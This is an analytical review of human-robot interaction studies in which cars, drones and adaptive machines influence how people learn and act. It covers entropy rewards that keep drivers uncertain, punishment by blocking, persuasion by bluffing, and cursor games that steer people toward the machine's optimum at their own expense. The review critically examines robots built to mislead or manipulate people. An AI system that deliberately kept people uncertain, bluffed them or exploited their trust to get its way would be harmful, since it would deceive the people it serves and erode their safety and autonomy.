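The full planner was rewarded, as in the original study, for slowing the person down and avoiding collisions, not for confusing people. People nevertheless found it the hardest of the three to predict, and felt that they had to change their own driving more. Its plan presumably varied because its estimate of the driver kept changing. It also searched for plans by random sampling, which may have added some variation. So it's unclear how much of its success came from being hard to predict and how much from choosing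 better moments to merge.

In the motivating example, the person is speeding and the car makes them drive safely. But the reward doesn't include a speed limit, and a car that stopped the person completely would score higher than one that slowed them to a legal speed. The study therefore measures how well the car obstructs people, and calling the result "defensive driving" assumes a goal that isn't part of the planner's reward.

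Both studies involved one robot and one person at a time, a limitation that Sagheb and colleagues discuss at the end of the 2025 paper. With several people, the hidden state must include a z and a φ for each person. If each person had two possible strategies and two possible sets of rules, five people would have 1,024 combinations. Designers could simplify the problem, but nobody knows yet which simplifications would work.

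### Keeping people uncertain on purpose

People who can predict a machine's behavior can protect themselves and decide whether to give way. A robot that benefits from being hard to predict partly takes away that ability. The 2022 version of the entropy term is especially awkward because it aims to make people uncertain whether the robot will try to avoid a collision, which someone walking past a drone has good reason to want to know. Uncertainty can also make people act unexpectedly, such as by braking hard in front of other traffic, and a planner that models only one driver doesn't account for the people behind.

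Sagheb and colleagues noted in 2022 that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions. They openly proposed the opposite, that robots "may mislead humans" to keep their influence. They compared this with human drivers, who never do the same thing in quite the same way. But most human drivers vary without meaning to, rather than to defeat one particular person's predictions.

The argument for some opacity is that a completely readable and cautious robot may make no progress, as in the bridge game. Slowing a speeding driver could also protect others. But influence doesn't always require uncertainty. Drivers slow down for a perfectly predictable speed bump even on the hundredth trip, because hitting it fast is unpleasant every time. The merging car loses its influence because it threatens a crash that its own planner is trying to avoid.

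A year later, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, described the earlier car's actions as "misleading". They wrote that they were "not interested in explicitly encouraging deceptive actions" and wanted to study cases where such behavior emerges from the best policy. That fairly describes the full planner in the driving study, since its designers didn't specify that it should be unpredictable. The drone's designers put the entropy term into the reward, so the description doesn't fit it.

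The 2025 paper describes its purpose as regulating influence, and warns that robots whose influence is left uncontrolled will harm the people around them. In its experiments, however, regulating influence only means maintaining it. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, argues instead that designers should model robots' influence explicitly and use it to keep people safe. The thesis deals with single interactions and leaves repeated ones to later work.

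The driving car would probably fail the test that Carroll and colleagues proposed, which requires people to rate a policy at least as highly as doing nothing. The participants' goal was to make progress while staying safe, and the car was designed to reduce their progress. It could pass only if the drivers also valued being slowed, or avoided enough crashes to make up for the lost progress.

### When hiding helps both sides

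In their 2023 work, Sagheb and colleagues studied robots that share a person's goal and found that time had the opposite effect. A person and a robot build a tower together, but the person doesn't know whether the robot can lift every block or only the small ones. A transparent robot picks blocks that reveal its ability, while an opaque robot behaves the same way whatever its ability. In simulations, opacity was the best policy more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. As interactions became longer, transparency was more often the better choice.

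The difference comes from how the person uses the information. On a shared task, showing what the robot can do takes extra time at first, but the team makes up that time if it works together long enough. When a car and a driver compete for the same gap, whatever the driver learns about the car helps them get past it, and they can use it again in later encounters.

Two short experiments supported the case for opacity on shared tasks. Thirty people shared control of a car online for three steps at a time, and another 13 each built eight towers with a real robot arm. Both groups earned significantly more with the opaque partner. The tower builders could tell which kind of robot they had 48% of the time when it was opaque, about the same as guessing, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of partner.

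These results don't support making a robot erratic. The opaque tower robot hid its ability by choosing the same blocks every time, so people could easily anticipate its next move. The drone, by contrast, hid its aims by varying how it crossed. The tower task's scoring also favored consistency. The team gained half a point when both partners picked the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. People may have done well because they could predict the robot's choices, even without knowing its abilities.

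People's ratings are also weak evidence of how they would feel about a robot that hides its aims to get its way. In the driving study's survey, people were asked only whether the car was predictable and whether they had changed their driving because of it. Later lane-merging experiments did measure trust.

### A threat that drivers can read

Cooper and colleagues found another way to keep drivers from taking advantage of a car. In the second version of their bridge game, the self-driving car normally followed the right-of-way rules. But if the person forced it to give way when it should have gone first, in the next round it drove onto the bridge and moved slowly enough to block the person for about 18 seconds. If the person behaved fairly after that, the car went back to following the rules.

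The researchers called this a Stackelberg punishment. The planner maximizes the car's own reward, assuming the person gives the best reply, but with a cap on what the person can earn:

maximize V_car(π, best reply to π), subject to V_person ≤ c

Here π is the car's policy and V is each side's expected reward. Without the cap, the formula gives an ordinary Stackelberg plan, which in this game is to take the bridge first every time, regardless of who has the right of way. The harshest punishment would be to block the person forever. Cooper and colleagues set c at 2 cents, which is severe but lets both cars finish.

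People earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the simplified game that the researchers used for planning, a person who crossed first could earn about 12 cents, and one who let the car go first about 10. Forcing the car to give way gained a person about 2 cents, but the punishment in the next round cost at least 8. Because the car can carry out this threat without crashing, the threat remains effective as people gain experience, and it works better as they come to understand it.

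Of the 31 people who forced this car to give way at least once, 14 never did it again. None of the 16 people in the comparison group stopped after one time, a significant difference (p = 0.0016). Among those who met the punishing car, 73% said they had driven fairly, compared with 32% of those who met the cautious one.

More than half of the 31 did force the car to give way again, though most stopped after a few punishments. Blocking the bridge to punish a driver delays the self-driving car too, and on a real road it would hold up everyone behind them. The method also depends on meeting the same driver again soon, which is common in a 20-round game but rare on a highway.

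The car also sounded its horn when someone forced it to give way, and throughout each punishment. The comparison car had no horn, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the horn and the punishment. Comments in the exit survey suggest that the punishment mattered more. But Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was blocking them.

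## Repeated lane merging: influence weighed against trust

The driving study with 20 people measured how well a car kept its influence over them, but not whether they trusted it. Mun and colleagues (July 2026) measured both, using a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. They argue that earlier controllers kept their influence by driving erratically, and that this reduces people's trust. Their controller, BAIT, balances influence against trust with a weight β.

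BAIT uses the two-level model from the previous section. The slow part, φ, is now a single number for what the driver expects of the car. At 0 the driver is sure the car will push in, and at 1 the driver is sure it will give way. The fast part, z, is the driver's current strategy, meaning the weights they put on making progress and on avoiding a collision. A driver who expects the car to give way puts more weight on progress and closes the gap, while one who expects it to push in puts more weight on avoiding a collision and slows down.

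The belief is hard to infer because it affects the driver's actions only through the strategy. A driver who brakes may expect the car to push in, or may just be cautious at that moment.

### Two layers of guesses

BAIT tracks the driver with a particle filter, a weighted set of guesses like the one Kamboj and colleagues used for motor learning. The filter keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each of these, 50 guesses about z. At every time step, the guesses about φ drift slightly, and each has a 2% chance of jumping to a random value so that the filter can recover from a mistake. The guesses about z move halfway towards the strategy that their φ implies, with some added noise.

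The filter then compares the guesses with two kinds of evidence. One is the driver's last five actions, with recent ones counting for more. A value of φ gains weight if the strategies attached to it make those actions likely. The other is geometric. From the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing, the program calculates a number y, which stands for what a driver would conclude from that movement about whether the car will give way. A moving average b then combines it with earlier movements:

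b(t) = 0.75·b(t−1) + 0.25·y(t)

This is the one-number learner with a learning rate of 0.25. Suppose b is 0.8, so the driver probably expects the car to give way, and the car then cuts in so decisively that y is 0. The new value of b is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. If the car keeps cutting in like this, b falls to 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 and 0.19 over the next four steps. The filter uses b as evidence only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the merging car is ahead, so that ordinary driving doesn't distort the estimate.

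The rate looks high for a belief that is supposed to build up over many encounters. Each step in the simulation lasts one second, so only about 6% of the earlier value of b would remain after ten seconds of negotiation. The "slow" belief takes about two and a half seconds to move halfway to a new value, compared with one second for the strategy. A commuter's belief about a car they had met every morning for a month would presumably change more slowly than this.

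### What the planner tries to make the driver believe

The planner generates 100 candidate plans for the next five seconds and predicts how each would affect the cars and the driver's belief. It then blends the plans to choose the car's movements, giving more weight to better-scoring plans. Running all the filter's guesses through every plan would take too long, so the planner uses only the average φ and the average z. For each second of a plan, it predicts the driver's action, moves both cars in simulation, and updates the belief with the formula above. A planning step takes about 0.11 seconds, which is fast enough for a real car.

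Averaging can make this controller underestimate how sure the driver is about what the car will do. Suppose half the filter's weight is on a φ of 0.1 and half on 0.9. The driver is fairly sure at either value, and the only uncertainty is in the filter's estimate of φ. But the average is 0.5, so the planner treats the driver as completely uncertain.

Plans with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge receive a penalty so large that they have almost no effect on the result. Among the remaining plans, the planner prefers those with a low belief cost:

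C = β·C_influence + (1 − β)·C_trust

C_influence = 0.8·(1 − H)² + 0.2·φ²

C_trust = 0.9·H² + 0.1·(1 − φ)²

H is the entropy, in bits, of the driver's belief about whether the car will give way. The formulas give these costs:

| Driver's belief φ | Entropy | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sure the car will push in) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
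| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1 (sure the car will give way) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With β at 1, the planner optimizes only for influence, and its reward is highest when the driver thinks the car has about a one-in-three chance of giving way. This is the entropy reward from the drone experiment with a slight push towards assertiveness. The reward at β = 0 is highest when the driver is certain that the car will give way. The formula's "trust" term therefore combines predictability with accommodation, and the planner does not estimate how much the driver actually trusts the car.

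β could take any value in between, but Mun and colleagues used only the two extremes. Their switching controller chooses one before each merge. It goes for influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7, and returns to the trust setting once neither is true.

### Assertive but transparent, in simulation

Mun and colleagues ran each controller 30 times with a simulated driver. In each run, the driver met the car 20 times in a row and carried their beliefs from one merge to the next. Influence was measured by how far the driver got along the lane, since a driver who yields makes less progress. Drivers progressed 1,958 units on average with the trust controller and 1,534 with the influence controller, which is 22% less. The switching controller fell in between. A plain Stackelberg car also lost its influence, while one with an added entropy reward did about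 as well as BAIT's influence controller.

The influence controller tries to seem unpredictable and assertive, while the trust controller tries to seem predictable and accommodating. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mun and colleagues tested a variant that tries to seem assertive but transparent, combining the trust controller's preference for low entropy with the influence controller's preference for a low φ. Drivers progressed 1,963 units with this variant, almost exactly as far as with the trust controller, so changing the preferred direction of the belief made almost no difference. Drivers made less progress with the influence controller, which prefers the same direction as the variant but high entropy. Mun and colleagues conclude that "predictability, not belief direction, governs influence".

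The simulated driver was programmed in a way that nearly guarantees these three numbers, although that reading of them is reasonable. The driver shifts towards caution when entropy is above 0.75, and immediately becomes aggressive when entropy stays below 0.70 for six steps. As Mun and colleagues describe this rule, it doesn't depend on what the driver is certain about. Entropy is below 0.70 when φ is above about 0.81 or below about 0.19, so a simulated driver convinced that the car will never give way becomes just as aggressive as one convinced that it always will. This contradicts the model inside BAIT's filter, in which a driver who expects the car never to give way would slow down.

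Mun and colleagues based the rule on earlier findings that people exploit predictable cars and become careful with unpredictable ones. But people could get past the predictable machines in those studies, so the findings provide little evidence about how people respond to a car that is predictable because it reliably takes the gap.

It's also doubtful that the variant made drivers see it as assertive. Its cost function strongly rewards certainty of either kind and only weakly favors one over the other. If a driver starts at φ = 0.8 and the variant uses the trust controller's weights, pushing in for five seconds would lower φ to 0.19, but the driver would become very uncertain along the way, for a total belief cost of about 3.6. Letting the driver become even surer that the car will give way costs only about 1.3. On belief cost alone, the "assertive" planner would choose to look accommodating.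 Mun and colleagues report how far drivers got with this variant but not what they came to believe about it, which would have settled the matter.

### What thirty drivers thought of it

Thirty people then drove the other car in the same simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. Each experienced 20 merges in a row with each of the three controllers, in an order that varied from person to person. Afterwards they rated statements about the car from 1 to 7. The median ratings were:

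| | Trust controller | Influence controller | Switching controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People got furthest along the lane with the trust controller, and they got further over repeated merges because they learned to exploit it. They made significantly less progress with the switching controller (p < 0.01), and their progress did not differ significantly between the switching and influence controllers (p = 0.811). Trust was significantly higher with the switching controller than with the influence controller (p = 0.0128, with a threshold of 0.0167 corrected for multiple comparisons).

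Switching therefore seems to recover some trust with little or no loss of influence. But a median of 3 is below the midpoint of the scale, so at least half the drivers still leaned towards not trusting the car. Drivers also found it harder to anticipate than the trust controller, with a median of 4 compared with 6. A car that uses each mode for some merges might get ratings between those of the two modes, whatever its reason for switching. The study had no car that switched at random or on a fixed schedule, so it can't show that BAIT's rule for switching matters.

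These drivers also didn't interact with any of the earlier controllers. Mun and colleagues left those controllers out because the Stackelberg car with an entropy reward had performed like BAIT's influence controller in simulation. Real drivers might still trust the two cars differently, so the claim that BAIT earns more trust than earlier methods is partly an assumption.

The ratings also can't show why people trusted the trust controller. It was predictable and it yielded, and people may have liked either trait or both. The variant that might have separated the two effects ran only in simulation.

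Mun and colleagues also tested the switching controller on a Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, which merged ten times in front of another GEM driven by a person. The driver consistently yielded. The test shows that the software can run in real time on a vehicle. The researchers tried no other controller on the GEM, so the driver might have yielded just as often to a simpler one.

### Checking inferred beliefs against themselves

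BAIT's planner depends on the filter's estimate of what the driver believes, so Mun and colleagues checked that estimate in simulation, where they knew the driver's φ. The filter's typical error was about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated driver updated φ with the same moving average that the filter receives as geometric evidence, so the driver's learning rule was in effect built into the filter's input. The test was harder in one respect, because the simulated driver's strategy could change abruptly in ways that the filter's model didn't include.

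Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data produced by the same model the method uses. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, attributes the term to Colton and Kress, who warned that the practice makes success trivial. Wirgin partly defends it because it can reveal that a problem has several solutions even when the model is exactly right. In his example, a single measurement of reflected light fits infinitely many mirror positions, and a second measurement at another frequency rules out the false ones. A similar test of BAIT could check whether different beliefs produce the same driving.

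Wirgin saw no risk of the inverse crime with real data, because nobody knows the process that produced them. With BAIT the problem comes back in another form. Nobody can measure a real driver's φ, so Mun and colleagues reconstructed "true" beliefs from the recordings of the 30 drivers and compared the filter's estimates with those. They acknowledge that the drivers' actions alone don't determine the beliefs. Their reconstruction therefore looks for beliefs and strategies that explain the actions while keeping three other things small:

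- the distance between each strategy and the one that the model assigns to that belief
- the distance between each belief and the moving average b
- sudden changes from one step to the next

The first two are assumptions from BAIT's own model. Suppose a driver has heard that these cars never give way and keeps φ at 0.1 throughout, while the car's hesitant approach has raised b to 0.7. If the driver's actions reveal little about φ, the reconstructed belief and the filter's estimate will both be close to 0.7, far from the driver's actual 0.1. Close agreement between them can show that the fast filter approximates a slower calculation with the same assumptions, but it is not independent evidence that drivers hold these beliefs.

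Even by this standard, the filter did poorly with the influence controller. Mun and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 0.72 for real drivers. Cross-entropy scores probability estimates, and lower is better. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, a constant estimate of 0.5 would have scored 0.69. With the trust controller, the filter did much better, scoring 0.32.

The filter's predictions of where drivers would steer are a fairer test, because the researchers could compare them with where drivers did steer. The errors were small and about the same for all three controllers. But a car's position over the next few seconds depends mostly on its present speed and direction, and Mun and colleagues don't compare the filter with a predictor that leaves out drivers' beliefs. A more direct check would be to ask drivers between merges how likely they think the robot car is to give way next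 time.

### Cars that are assertive and easy to read

Other experiments give some idea of how people respond to the kind of car BAIT's user study left out. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 people drove through intersections without traffic lights in virtual reality. One type of self-driving car never yielded, another always did, and a third used a model trained on human drivers to respond to the person's driving. People reported less hesitation with the car that never yielded than with the one that always did (p = 0.007). One participant said it was easy to know to yield because the car was "firmly deciding to go".

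This is the opposite of what BAIT's simulated driver would do, but it's weak evidence about repeated encounters because people met each type of car only four times, in random order, and all the cars looked the same. The car that always yielded was also harder to read than the other type because it crept forward slowly, which several people found confusing.

The assertive car's behavior was clear, but Yang and colleagues found that it caused the most stress, and 20 people called it aggressive. The responsive car caused the least stress, with no more hesitation than the assertive one. BAIT's trust controller would probably have received lower comfort ratings if it had been equally predictable but refused to give way.

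The way a car merges also affects how much drivers trust it. In a simulator study with 25 drivers, Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?*, varied how a car prepared to merge in slow traffic. After signalling, the car had to drop back a little to leave a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Drivers trusted it more when it braked gently than when it braked hard. When it braked gently, they trusted it more if it began after one second rather than three. So a merging car can gain trust by acting promptly, at least if it brakes gently. But this car merged behind anyone who refused to let it in, so drivers who met it every day might learn to refuse.

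In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) propose a way for a car to keep influencing drivers without hiding its policy. They write that relying on unpredictability "can be criticized as a form of strategic dishonesty". Their car commits to a rule, known to drivers, for when it will nudge forward at an intersection.

Suppose the car intends to go in 20% of encounters and to stop in the rest. A driver who pushes through gains 1 point if the car stops and loses 3 if it goes. A driver who waits loses 1 point if the car stops and nothing if it goes. Pushing through is better unless the chance that the car will go is at least 40%. If the car nudges forward only when it intends to go, the driver waits in 20% of encounters. But if it also nudges in 37.5% of the encounters in which it intends to stop, a nudge means a 40% chance of going,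 which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. The driver then waits in half of all encounters, even though they know the car's rule.

Peng and colleagues then add a trust level T between 0 and 1:

belief after a nudge = (1 − T)·(belief before) + T·(belief of a fully trusting driver)

The less drivers trust the car, the more honest its signals have to be. In this example, with T at 0.5, the car has to go after at least 60% of its nudges. It can therefore bluff in only about 17% of the encounters where it stops, and the driver waits in a third of all encounters. A driver with T below 0.25 can't be persuaded at all, because even if the car nudged only when it was certain to go, the driver would put the chance of its going below 40%.

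In this model, a trusting driver is easier to influence, so trust and influence don't conflict as they do in BAIT's cost function. This can also be dangerous, as Losey and Sadigh (2019) had already warned in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, because robots can exploit people's assumption that a robot's actions are the best for its aims. A public rule limits this exploitation, but real drivers would have to know the rule and how often the car bluffs. Peng and colleagues tested their rule only in simulation, where the car knew the driver's trust level and that level stayed the same throughout an interaction. A real driver who kept seeing the car nudge forward and then stop might well trust the next nudge less.

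## When the machine adapts while the person is learning

Most of the robots described so far had finished learning before people used them in the experiments. Other machines keep adapting during use. An exoskeleton, for example, may change how much it helps while its wearer is still getting used to it. The person and the machine then form a coupled dynamical system, in which each one's changes alter the problem the other is solving.

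Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested where such pairs settle. They ran three main experiments with 20 people each, all recruited online. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position was h, from −1 to 1. A program chose a second number, m, which participants couldn't see. The bar showed the person's cost, which depended on both numbers, and the machine had a different cost:

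c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

### Two places to settle

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. To find it, take the slope of each cost with respect to that side's own action and set it to zero. This gives each side's best reply to the other:

h = m/3 − 2/15 and m = h

Both hold only at h = m = −0.2.

At a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses an action knowing how the machine will reply. (The roles were reversed for the merging cars in earlier sections.) Since the machine's best reply is to copy h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The table gives the costs at these two points and at three others.

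| | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (explained below) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The person and the machine would both be better off at the machine's optimum than at the Nash point. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden describe the general problem in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*. If a single learner improves step by step until it settles, it has reached a local optimum, but this isn't guaranteed for two coupled learners.

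### Slow machines and fast ones

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly took a small step that lowered its own cost. For this cost function, the rule is

m(t+1) = m(t) + α(h(t) − m(t))

This is the one-number learner from the first section, with the machine as the learner and the person's action as the observation. The adaptation rate α corresponds to η. The machine updated 60 times a second, so it took about four seconds to close half the gap to h at α = 0.003 and about a tenth of a second at α = 0.1.

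If the person also took small steps and treated m as constant, α would make no difference to where the pair settled. They would stop only when neither could improve alone, which is the Nash condition at any speed. But someone who moves the cursor and watches the bar sees the effect of the move and of the machine's response together. Let s be the share of the move that the machine has matched by the time the person judges the result. The person then stops at

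h = (22s − 10)/(50 + 10s)

This equals −0.2 when s is 0 and 0.2 when s is 1. If the person waits half a second before judging each move, the predictions are:

| Adaptation rate α | 0 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the move matched | 0% | 9% | 26% | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| Where the person settles | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The outcome therefore depends on the machine's speed relative to the person's. Someone who waits longer before judging each move will end up closer to the Stackelberg point with the same machine. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who estimates slopes in roughly this way, and the simulation reproduced the shift from one equilibrium to the other.

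Real participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates. Their average action, calculated from the reported test statistics comparing it with both equilibria, was about −0.18 with the slowest machine and 0.19 with the fastest. Neither average differed significantly from the prediction. People had better outcomes with the faster machine, and the machine's own outcome was no worse.

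The result for the slowest machine is less informative than it looks, because at α = 0 the machine didn't adapt. The researchers had fixed its action at the Nash value of −0.2, so people only had to find their best reply to a constant.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with actions in one or two dimensions and 30 people per version. People again settled near the Nash point at α = 0.001, near the Stackelberg point at α = 0.1, and about halfway between them at α = 0.01. This time the slow machine moved, but in the main version its starting action was 0.1, already close to its Nash action of 0.13.

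Another 30 people also saw a grid of shaded dots showing what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same. Their actions shifted towards the Nash point, where people's costs are higher. The display was accurate at each moment but left out how the machine would respond, so following it could lead people to a worse result. The shift may instead have come from the sampling rate, which was 24 samples a second instead of 60. If the machine updated once per sample, as in the earlier study, it also adapted more slowly in real time, and that alone would push people towards Nash.

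In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found that pairs of people also mostly settled at Nash solutions in movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. Individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, reached cooperative solutions instead.

### A machine that learns how the person responds

In the second experiment, the machine set m in proportion to the cursor's position, m = Lh, and adjusted the slope L between trials. Trials came in pairs of 20 seconds each, and in the second of each pair the machine added a small constant to m. Dividing the change in the person's action by the change in the machine's gave an estimate of how the person responds, L_H. The machine then switched to the best slope for a partner who responds in that way:

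L = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H)

The machine began with L = 1, which means copying the person. Someone who replies optimally has an L_H of −0.2, so the next slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. The new slope changes the person's best response, which changes the machine's next slope, and L rises through 1.26 and 1.30 until it reaches 1.35. At that point each side's expectation of the other is correct, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

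By the last pair of trials, L averaged about 1.31, and the average actions were about 0.25 for the person and 0.33 for the machine. These actions were most of the way from the Stackelberg point to the predicted 0.28 and 0.37, but still significantly short of those values.

At the predicted point, the machine's cost is more than twice what it was when the machine copied the person, while the person's cost is a quarter lower. Learning about the person raises the machine's cost because the machine chooses each new slope as if the person's response were fixed, when the new slope actually changes that response. The merging cars that ignored changes in drivers' response rules had a similar flaw.

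### Steering people to the machine's optimum

The machine in the third experiment accounted for this effect without modelling the person. It again used m = Lh, but tried two slightly different values of the slope L in each pair of trials and compared its cost at the end. It then moved L in the direction that had lowered the cost.

For example, at L = 1 the person's best reply is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. At L = 1.1 the reply is 0.23 and the cost is 0.026. The steeper slope raises the machine's cost, so the machine lowers L, to about 0.88 with the step size that Chasnov and colleagues used. The person adapts to the new slope, and the process repeats.

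To see where it ends, substitute m = Lh into the person's cost:

c_H = ½(1 − 2L/3 + 7L²/15)h² + ((10 − 22L)/75)h + 0.096

The middle term disappears when L is 5/11 (about 0.45). Moving the cursor either way from zero then makes the bar taller, so the person keeps it at zero. At that point m is also zero, and the machine has reached its optimum.

| Slope L | Person's best reply | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
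|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person makes the best available choice in every row, but their cost rises by a fifth from the first row to the last. After nine updates, people's average action was about 0.04, based on the test statistics, and the machine's average cost had fallen by roughly 80%.

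Neither figure differed significantly from the predicted zero, but the reported statistics are inconsistent, which weakens this support. In tests like these, the t statistic is roughly the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of people. For the person's final action, the 2023 preprint reports a t of 2.1 and an effect size of 0.7, which implies about ten people, but it states that all the tests used 20. With 20 people, a t of 2.1 would be right at the usual threshold for significance. The final slope averaged about 0.53, significantly different from 5/11, perhaps because nine updates were too few.

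The large fall in the machine's cost doesn't depend on that detail. In variations of the experiment, people also ended up near the machine's optimum when L started at 0, when the researchers moved the optimum to other points on a small grid, and when both costs had a different mathematical form.

This kind of steering works only if people keep choosing what is best for them in the current trial. If someone held the cursor at 0.2 whatever the machine did, the machine's cost would be lowest at L = 1, so it would go back to copying, and the person's cost would stay at 0.080. To do this, a participant would need to know that the machine was adjusting to them, but they could see only a bar. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at the same level, and write that algorithms may need limits when their goals conflict with people's.

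### The same method in the person's interest

In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) used similar tests to find what is best for the person. The person and the machine now share one cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but only the person gets information about it, from the size of a circle on the screen. The machine starts with a guess (ĥ, m̂) at the best pair of actions. In one trial, it holds m at m̂, and the value where h settles becomes the new ĥ. In the other, it shifts m from m̂ by as much as the person moves away from ĥ, and the value where m settles becomes the new m̂.

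If people reply optimally, the first round corrects ĥ completely, and each later round halves the error in m̂. In the simplest version, 80 people played ten rounds from eight starting guesses, and the machine's estimates converged on the optimum much as they did in the simulations. Three versions with more dimensions, each with 20 people, also converged. The researchers screened out anyone who repeatedly failed to find the lowest cost in practice trials, so the results may not hold for people who are worse at finding it.

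Both this machine and the steering one keep their policy fixed during each trial, which gives the person time to settle before the next update. This avoids a problem described in *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design social and economic policies. If both sides learn at similar rates, the policy always suits people's past behavior, and learning may become unstable. The paper suggests a similar remedy, in which the policy changes more slowly than people adapt to it.

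### Muscles and wrists

Real interfaces often have to adapt before the person has finished learning. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied 14 people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a target. Electrodes on the skin recorded muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor velocity (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). The decoder adapted to the user while the user was learning to control it.

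In a doctoral thesis on the same project, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) reports that the decoder's learning rate affected performance and could disrupt this joint adaptation. Penalizing the decoder's "effort" also changed how much effort users made, but not how well they followed the target. That could be useful in rehabilitation, where a therapist may want a patient to use a muscle more.

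In theory, a decoder doesn't always need to adapt. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) showed in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, an adapting decoder can't do better than the best fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally. In practice, that fixed decoder is hard to find in advance because people's bodies and nervous systems differ.

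*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* gives an example of how quickly a person and a robot settle. The robot helped twenty people with wrist movements while estimating the cost function behind each person's actions. Participants alternated between two minutes with this help and one minute without it. In the plotted example, the estimates levelled off after about 20 seconds. That time includes both the person's adaptation and the robot's updates to its estimates, so it doesn't measure how fast the person learned. If the robot's estimator were slow, a person who adapted in two seconds and one who adapted in 15 could produce similar curves.

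### Where people settle and how they get there

The cursor experiments provide good evidence that a simple model can predict where people will settle. The model needs only the person's cost, the machine's rule, and the assumption that people find the lowest point on the bar. The experiments provide much less evidence about how people learn along the way. Two people with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.9 would end up at the same place if the machine's policy stayed fixed for long enough, so we couldn't tell them apart by their final actions. A robot that plans its teaching, like the one that exaggerated an arm's bias, also needs to predict what people do before they settle.

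The task was also unusually easy to model. Researchers assigned the costs, the display updated them continuously, and nobody had to control more than two numbers. A driver deciding whether to yield has no such display and may care about several things, including whether the other car seems to be taking advantage.

People in the steering experiment also had little time or information to work out what the machine was doing. They played for less than seven minutes, and nothing on the screen showed the machine's aims. Drivers in the merging studies, by contrast, could see the other car and met it many times, and they learned to get past it.

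## When people learn faster, slower or differently than the model assumes

In the cursor experiments, the machine could wait for people to settle, so their learning rates hardly mattered. But when a robot exaggerates to speed up learning, the learning rate determines how much it should exaggerate.

A made-up example with the one-number learner shows the effect of a wrong guess. Let e be the error in the person's belief, meaning the belief minus the true value, and let d be the robot's exaggeration. The person observes the true value plus d, which leaves an error of

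(1 − η)e + ηd

A robot that assumes a rate of η̂ and tries to remove the whole error in one step will choose

d = −((1 − η̂)/η̂)·e

If the person learns at rate η but the robot assumes η̂, the error left after one correction is (1 − η/η̂)e. Repeating the correction shrinks the error only if η is below 2η̂. The table starts from an error of 1 and compares a robot that assumes a rate of 0.2, one that exaggerates only by −e, and one that doesn't exaggerate.

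| Person's real learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, after one movement | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Full correction, after three | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | −1.00 | −3.38 |
| Exaggerating by −e, after one | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
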